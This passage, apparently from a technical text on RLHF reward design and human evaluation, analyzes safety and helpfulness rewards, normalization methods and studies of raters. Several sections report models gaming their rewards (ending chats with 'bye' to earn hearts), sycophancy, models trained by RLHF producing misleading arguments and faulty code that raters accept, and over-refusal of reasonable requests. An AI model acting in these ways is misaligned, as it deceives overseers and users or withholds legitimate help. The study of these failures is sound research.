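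For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and each outperformed the other on its own task. When annotators considered one response significantly better, the safety model agreed with them on 94.3% of safety comparisons, versus 89.9% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with them 80.7% of the time, versus 64.6% for the safety model. These results do not show how either model would compare with a single reward model trained on all the data. The separation was also incomplete, because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons.

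A **switching rule** then decided which of the two scores to use. With *R*_s as the safety score and *R*_h as the helpfulness score, the reward was

*R* = *R*_s if the prompt carried a safety tag or *R*_s < 0.15, and *R*_h otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above that threshold. If a prompt had no tag, the reward for those missed responses depended only on their helpfulness score. The rule also makes the reward jump at the threshold. An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, making the answer safer doesn't increase its reward. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so a curt refusal can score as well as a careful explanation.

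### A limit with an adaptive multiplier

A constraint lets developers set the limit and leaves the weight to the training algorithm. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They used a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a **cost model** *c*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Training solves

maximize E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π, ρ), subject to E[*c*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ *d*

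where *d* is the limit on the average cost. Leaving the KL term aside, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective that the algorithm works with as

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ(*c*(*x*, *y*) − *d*)]

The multiplier λ, the weight on harm, rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, and a more cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Training favors the riskier answer when λ is below 0.67 and the cautious one when λ is above that.

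*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the update as

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · *J*

where α sets the speed and *J* is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit. With λ at 1, α at 0.1 and a cost 0.5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating λ.

*Safe RLHF* divides the combined signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ doesn't produce very large updates. It also subtracts half the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. After the division, the total weight of the KL penalty doesn't depend on λ, so more pressure to reduce harm doesn't loosen the limit on how far the policy can move.

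A limit on cost requires a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks because only the differences between its scores matter. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a cost model trained on harmfulness comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each response. Training uses the labels to push costs above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

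But the average cost can be below zero even when violations are not rare. If 95 responses each have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, although 5% of the responses are seriously unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that the method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model is likely to meet the limit. Its alternative requires high statistical confidence, as the 20-violation rule does for checkpoint R. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. These changes address averaging and sampling error, but any guarantee about the cost model's scores applies to actual harm only if the cost model is right.

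*BeaverTails* (2023) used a cost model to score the harmfulness of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to prompts designed to provoke harm. The scores fell after Safe RLHF training. This shows that the method can lower the proxy, but showing that the responses became less harmful would require human judgments or another held-out signal.

Adaptive multipliers can also limit overoptimization. Moskovitz and colleagues used them in 2023 with several reward models to keep each model's score from rising past the point where it stopped being useful. For the medical assistant, this could mean capping the reward for a warm tone. Developers would first have to use a trusted measure of the target to find where to set the cap.

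### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

Many safety methods train a model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how much that decision can depend on wording. Given two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

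Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer directly, give general information without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model gives each response a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

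*r* = *h* · *s*

A response with a severe safety violation gets a safety score *s* of 0 and no reward, however useful it is. A response can get a high helpfulness score *h* by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering a constructive alternative.

Four invented responses to one sensitive question show how the formulas differ. The constraint uses a fixed λ of 2 and a cost of 1 − *s*. The Llama 2 columns apply Llama 2's switching rule to the same scores.

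| Response | *h* | *s* | Sum | Llama 2, no tag | Llama 2, safety tag | *h* − 2(1 − *s*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Useful answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

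The equal-weight sum gives the dangerous answer almost as much reward as a bare refusal. Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts gives both refusals the same reward. The product avoids both problems but ranks the answer with too much detail first, because its extra helpfulness makes up for a moderate violation. Multiplying by *s*² instead would reduce that answer's reward to 0.32 and put the useful refusal first. So using the product also involves a choice about how much harm a helpful answer may cause, even though the formula has no explicit weights.

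Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two models that otherwise had the same training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and generated four responses to each. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer and left overall safety on malicious requests about the same. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but safety fell slightly on those about illicit behavior.

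The scoring method explains part of the gain in helpfulness. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Training rewarded the same kinds of indirect help. The scores also cover only safe responses, so the two models' averages come from somewhat different sets of answers.

The human evaluation is stronger evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five people compared the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's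 responses clearly unsafe.

Violations also differ in severity, which a violation rate doesn't measure. Among unsafe responses to biology prompts, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But these two models differ in much more than safety training. Even in the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was trained with different fine-tuning examples and a different reward, so the experiment supports the combination of changes but does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

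### Rules and rubrics

Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues, as dividing a policy into clauses that provide more detailed feedback. A single safety score does not show which part of the policy a response broke. For the medical assistant, clauses could require refusals to be polite, avoid lecturing and name a source of help. An LLM judge could check each clause separately, and developers could revise one clause without collecting a new set of comparisons.

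Rubric rewards extend this approach to the content of answers. A **rubric** is a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. If *z*_i is 1 when the response meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*_i is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric reward is

*r* = Σ *w*_i *z*_i / Σ *w*_i

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric for grading the answer gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point for each of eight other qualities, such as a clear layout and an explanation of possible causes. An answer that has all eight qualities but omits the emergency advice scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that gives the advice but has only two of the qualities scores 7/13, or 0.54. Developers could give the emergency advice more weight or give no points to answers without it. A rubric makes these scoring decisions visible, but the policy can still learn to produce answers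 that the judge marks as meeting a criterion even though they don't do what the criterion was meant to require.

### Normalizing several rewards

The training algorithm can change the effect of the weights developers assign to reward signals. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the response's **advantage**, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less probable.

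Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when developers add several rewards together before normalizing them. Suppose two responses are each graded pass or fail on helpfulness and safety. If one fails both tests and the other passes one, their total rewards are 0 and 1. If the better response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, although the better response passed twice as many tests in the second. Their alternative normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the sums across the batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

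*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO treats any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum identically. *LightningRL* (2026), which studies a different type of language model, also found that normalizing each reward separately left fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages. Separate normalization helps with differences in scale too. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, helpfulness can dominate the sum, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives as one reason for normalizing each reward separately.

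The method does not resolve a direct conflict between helpfulness and safety. Suppose two of three responses are helpful but unsafe, and the third is safe but unhelpful. Every response has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues use this pattern of rewards as an example of a difference their method would preserve. But the two rewards are exact opposites here, so with equal weights their normalized values also cancel, and developers still have to decide which aim matters more.

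Normalization can also exaggerate small differences. If 15 of 16 responses pass a safety check and one fails, the failing response gets a safety advantage of −3.75. If the responses instead get graded safety scores, and 15 score 0.99 while one scores 0.98, the lowest-scoring response also gets −3.75. The trivial difference then affects training as much as a dangerous answer would, unless the developers add a large enough constant to the standard deviation or ignore small differences.

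In tool-use experiments averaged over five runs, a small model trained with Liu and colleagues' method reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Writing less was easier than solving the problems, so the models quickly learned to be brief and at first became less accurate. Reducing the weight on brevity to three quarters or half of its original value barely changed the share of overlong responses.

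Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate normalization, this change raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were too long.

These experiments did not include safety or refusals, but they are still relevant because refusing is an easy way to earn a safety reward, just as stopping early is an easy way to earn a reward for brevity. If the easier reward dominates, changing its weight may have little effect until the change is large. For the medical assistant, developers could reward a friendly tone only when the answer passes the dose check, so that tone could not make up for a dosing error.

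### Who sets the weights and limits

The two percentages in a refusal test come from different groups of requests, so one percentage point can represent a different number of requests in each. Suppose a million requests to the medical assistant include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 acceptable ones that resemble them, and the model makes false refusals only among those 50,000.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers per million requests | False refusals per million requests |
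|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 6,000 |
| Q | 60 | 1,500 |
| R | 30 | 2,500 |

Choosing R over Q prevents 30 unsafe answers and adds 1,000 false refusals, or about 33 for each unsafe answer prevented. Choosing P over R prevents only 10 more unsafe answers and adds 3,500 false refusals, or 350 for each one prevented. If harmful requests were ten times as common, the ratios would be about 3 and 35. Reasonable limits therefore depend on who uses the assistant and how serious each error is.

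Engineers can calculate these ratios, but they have no special authority to decide how many people should go without help to prevent one dangerous answer. Physicians can judge how severe an error is, and patients can describe how a refusal harms them. They can discuss limits more easily than weights, because a limit describes behavior rather than a step in a calculation. Publishing the limits before testing also makes it harder for a company to adjust them afterward to fit the checkpoint it prefers.

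The definition of a violation matters as much as the limit. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behavior when it adopted safe-completions. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse requests that sought advice for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a general overview of how car thieves operate is permitted. A change like this can lower both the violation rate and the false refusal rate without any change in the model, so developers comparing old and new models should grade both under the same policy.

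### Adding a signal gives the model more to exploit

One objection to all these methods is that each new reward gives the policy another flawed measure to exploit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this in a real product at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart emoji, which happened for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, none trained directly on this score, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among real users.

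They then added the prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, which kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. They tested each resulting model on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on predicted heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
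| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most strongly optimized model learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes repeating its farewell at every turn. The safety score also fell in both models trained on heart reactions. The new signal had predicted users' reactions very well, but the policy still exploited it. A thumbs-up signal played a similar role in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

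The helpfulness and safety rewards did not stop this, although they may have limited it. A "bye" can be polite and safe, so neither reward is likely to penalize it much. Adding signals helps when they score an exploit differently, just as averaging works best when errors are independent. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, which would reduce the reward for an unnecessary farewell. They did not test this, and a policy could still learn responses that exploit both rewards at once.

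The better reply to the objection is to keep some signals out of training. Han and colleagues tracked the share of messages containing "bye", which was not part of the reward, and the problem was visible in that share while heart reactions were still rising. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers played a similar role, since their judgments were not part of the reward and they applied their own idea of safety.

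Meta also kept a more general reward model as a check on Llama 2 and saw no divergence from the rewards used in training. But that model and Llama 2's own reward models were both trained on public preference data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people who had no part in producing the training data.

For the medical assistant, the developers could train on helpfulness, safety and an automatic dose check, and use one set of refusal prompts to choose among checkpoints. They would keep a second set of harmful and borderline prompts for the final check, and physicians would grade the answers. If R met both limits on the first set but not on the second, they should not release it. If they then used the second set to repair R, they would need new prompts before they could trust the rates.

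## Studies of human evaluation

The medical assistant's developers check every cheaper measurement against physicians' grades. Human judgment is a suitable standard because a person can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. But it is still a proxy, because raters hurry, trust a confident tone and like answers that agree with them. A policy trained on their choices can exploit these tendencies.

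### Four ways to ask people

| Format | What the rater does | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Small differences between similar models | Faults that both answers share |
| Absolute rating | Scores an answer on a fixed scale or marks listed errors | Whether an answer is good enough | Small differences, and errors that are not on the list |
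| Expert review | Checks an answer against sources, with enough time | Factual and technical errors | Rare errors, because experts can review few answers |
| Open-ended testing | Talks with the model and follows up anything odd | Problems nobody listed, such as a change in manner | How often a problem occurs |

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used both comparisons and ratings to train and test models that summarize Reddit posts. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguity is easier to notice without having seen the post. They rated summaries on seven-point scales with written rules. A summary with any claim not in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The best model's summaries got the top overall score 45% of the time, compared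 with 23% for the posters' own summaries. A win rate would have shown that the model was better, but not that more than half of its summaries fell short of the top score.

An overall score also doesn't show the rater's reasons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so a team that wants both kinds of judgment should use separate raters for each.

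Raters who use a checklist of faults still don't fully separate one fault from another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt, to test their attention. The raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them than in answers shown with the right prompt. The prompt has no bearing on whether an answer's statements are true.

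Open-ended testing depends most on the tester. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica grants that experts who use a model freely may notice subtle shifts that benchmarks and crowd ratings miss. Some did before the GPT-4o release, but OpenAI went ahead with it anyway. She doubts that such judgments are stable, however, because people's idea of appropriate behavior changes as they learn what the models can do. Developers can measure a behavior that a tester suspects by writing prompts to provoke it and counting how often it occurs.

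### How far raters agree

In the summarization study, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On summaries from one baseline model, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement with one another rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from overlooked details or unclear standards, although discussion can also make people conform.

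Stiennon and colleagues had to work to reach these rates. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had found little agreement between their hired labelers and themselves. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers on shared examples with immediate feedback, answered questions in a chat room, and gave everyone some of the same comparisons to spot those who diverged. They also put one standard type of comparison into most batches, because a shift in the labelers' preference on it would indicate that their standards were drifting.

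Raw agreement is misleading when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose two physicians each flag 5% of the assistant's answers as dangerous and agree on 92% of all answers. That sounds reassuring, but they flagged only 1% of the answers in common, so four out of five answers that one physician considered dangerous looked acceptable to the other. Cohen's kappa, one of the agreement measures that *Bridging the Gap* (2023) lists, corrects for chance:

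κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so κ is only 0.16. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, and reported 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. The two physicians would score 0.91 on AC1. The same labels can therefore show very low or near-perfect agreement depending on the statistic, so a team should report the underlying counts alongside it.

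### The cost of detecting a small difference

Suppose raters prefer the new version of the assistant in a share *p* of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing *p* from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the developers need about

*n* = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

comparisons, each on a different prompt.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
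| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a 53% win rate would take physicians 2,200 hours, at half an hour per answer and two answers per comparison. Developers often have to choose between training recipes that differ by no more than this, so they rely on reward models and LLM judges even when they know the faults of both.

Labeler errors further increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose a careful expert would prefer the new version in 53% of pairs, and hired labelers match the expert 72% of the time, with mistakes equally likely in either direction. The labelers would then prefer the new version in only 51.3% of pairs, and detecting that preference would take about 11,300 comparisons. In the summarization study, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. At 77% agreement, about 7,500 pairs would be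 enough, but with three labels per pair they would require about 22,400 labels. Labeling new pairs is therefore a more efficient way to compare two models than relabeling old ones. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison for a similar reason. Second opinions are more useful when the judgment of a single answer matters, such as whether it is dangerous.

### Human ratings as optimization gets stronger

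Experiments with a gold reward don't show whether people would see the same decline. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asking labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better. With stronger optimization, the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

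This evidence covers only one task, one fairly small reward model, and damage that the labelers could see. If a policy exploits a weakness in the labelers themselves, their ratings keep rising.

The study also shows that a metric can stop tracking human preferences as models improve. ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, counts words and phrases shared with a reference text. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of the latter comparisons. The model trained on human feedback had not been trained on ROUGE, but its summaries had moved into a range where ROUGE scores no longer matched labelers' preferences.

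### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects judgments of fact by instructing models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors without seeing these instructions, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Refusals are left out here.

| Instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
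|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the tone where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so their error rates are uncertain. But the gap between the two groups' rates was 22 percentage points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones, and the difference between those gaps is a little over two standard errors.

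The study instructed crowdworkers to look facts up but gave them little financial reason to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Hosking and colleagues think that trained and well-motivated annotators would reduce the problem. Developers of the medical assistant could also rewrite a sample of answers in a flat tone, without changing the content, and see whether the grades change.

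### Agreeable answers

A model is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the data used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and used these features to predict which response people preferred. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted people's preferences. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

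No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six points. Training can amplify an effect of that size. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward that is higher by 0.24. If the reference policy gave an agreeable answer half the time and an otherwise equal frank answer the other half, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective with β at 0.1 would give the agreeable answer 92% of the time. Actual training stops short of that maximum and rewards many features at once. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

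The 2023 analysis did not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from other agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. An LLM judge first assessed whether the user's claim was valid and then scored each response from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

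| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring. Visitors there vote on answers to their own messages, and they favored validation most clearly in a category where it was unwarranted. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8% to 16.3%, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. What a reward model learns therefore depends on who rates the answers and in what role.

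Asking users whether a model flatters them is unlikely to help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. For the medical assistant, the developers could collect questions in which a patient states a mistaken belief, and have physicians who did not write the questions judge whether the assistant's answer corrects that belief.

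### When training makes errors harder to see

A bias in raters does more damage if training teaches the policy to exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The models had two tasks, writing short programs and answering questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The researchers knew the correct result for both tasks. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

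| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

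Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original's. When the reward was true correctness, correctness rose and the model's errors misled people far less often.

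Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a stronger criticism of the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model never received the passage, and the policy received a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. Neither model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the training could reward only persuasiveness. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

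Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer base model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. With the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again removed the passage from the reward model and truncated the policy's copy, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two rewards. In the programming task, they found milder truncation, which affected roughly a third of the problems.

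The human results still show that training a model can make people worse at judging its answers while raising their approval of them. The study can't show how often ordinary training has this effect, and the size of the effect in the reading task is probably inflated because the reward model scored answers without the passage. Hurried raters are in a similar position. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, too many to read in three minutes, and even before the model was trained, the raters did little better than guessing. A physician who grades an answer about drug interactions without the patient's medication list has the same problem. Before collecting any preferences, developers can test whether raters with the planned time and materials can tell known right answers from known wrong ones.

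Another remedy is to have a model help raters, for example by splitting up the task, writing tests, criticizing the answer or arguing the opposing side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. A trial of such help for the medical assistant should therefore include answers that earlier physicians wrongly approved. It should also count how often assisted physicians reject correct answers, since a model that objected to every answer would catch every error.

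### Selecting models by public votes

Developers can exploit raters' weaknesses without training on their votes by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the results. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

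Choosing the highest-rated of the 27 versions is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of responses. Suppose the versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, about what Frick and colleagues had after six days of voting. The highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average, purely by chance. If the versions also differ in flattery or confidence, choosing the top one selects for those too, and collecting more votes won't remove that error.

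The companies that appear most often also receive the most data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data clearly helps on Arena-like prompts, but the gain could reflect real improvement as well as fitting to patterns specific to the site. As they disclose, many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They mainly recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time.

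Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score inflates that score, even in a careful private evaluation. If physicians grade 100 answers from each of 20 checkpoints, and every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 86%, the highest measured pass rate will be about 6.5 points too high on average. The developers should ask physicians to grade new answers from the chosen checkpoint before reporting its pass rate.

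### Correcting an LLM judge with a small human sample

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers, and people can check some of its grades, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their sycophancy judge. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 examples, and the agreed verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of 99 others. The experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts on inappropriate agreement, whereas the gaps in the table above come from a seven-step scale. An agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. A judge that is wrong on 8% of answers might be too lenient on all of them, or too strict on half and too lenient on the rest.

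**Prediction-powered inference** uses the human-rated sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 400, it passes 91% and people pass 86%. The judge is therefore about 5 points too lenient, and the corrected pass rate is 92 − (91 − 86) = 87%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one for each sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance that can be written as

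*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*D* − *b*²)/*m*

where *p* is the judge's pass rate on the *n* answers that it grades alone, *m* is the number of answers that people also label, *D* is the share of those on which judge and people disagree, and *b* is the judge's bias. If they disagree on 9%, the variance is 0.0736/10,000 + 0.0875/400, and the 95% margin is 2.9 points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give 86%, with a margin of 3.4 points. The judge's figure alone would be 92% with a margin of only half a point, which is very precise and probably wrong.

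The gain is modest, equal to about 130 extra human labels, because 91% agreement is only 5 points higher than a judge would get by passing every answer. Correcting a judge that passed everything would return the same estimate as the human labels alone. If the judge disagreed with people on only 4% of answers and was 3 points too lenient, the margin would shrink to 2.0 points, which would otherwise take more than 1,100 human labels.

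A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its grades carry little information. It adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates to the human pass rate, here 86 + λ(92 − 91). The best λ in this example is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 86.7% with a margin of 2.8 points. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), PPI++ does at least as well as the human labels alone when samples are large. With very few labels, the original method can do worse than human labels alone, so the software that accompanies the paper requires at least 15. This is only the minimum for the statistics to work, and with 15 human labels and no judge, the margin in this example would be almost 18 points.

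The correction depends on how developers choose the answers that people label. If physicians see only the answers that the judge flagged as doubtful, the estimated bias applies only to those answers. Most versions of the correction also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people compare next. A leaderboard that uses the votes so far to choose the next pair of models breaks this assumption, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for that case. Rare errors are also hard to check. A sample of 400 answers will probably not include an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, and without an example, the correction can't show whether the judge would catch it.

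The method also treats the human labels as the truth. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, while careful checking found them in 24.6%. With labels like these, the method would pull an accurate judge toward the same mistake. A few hundred labels from physicians with enough time may therefore be more useful than thousands from hurried raters.

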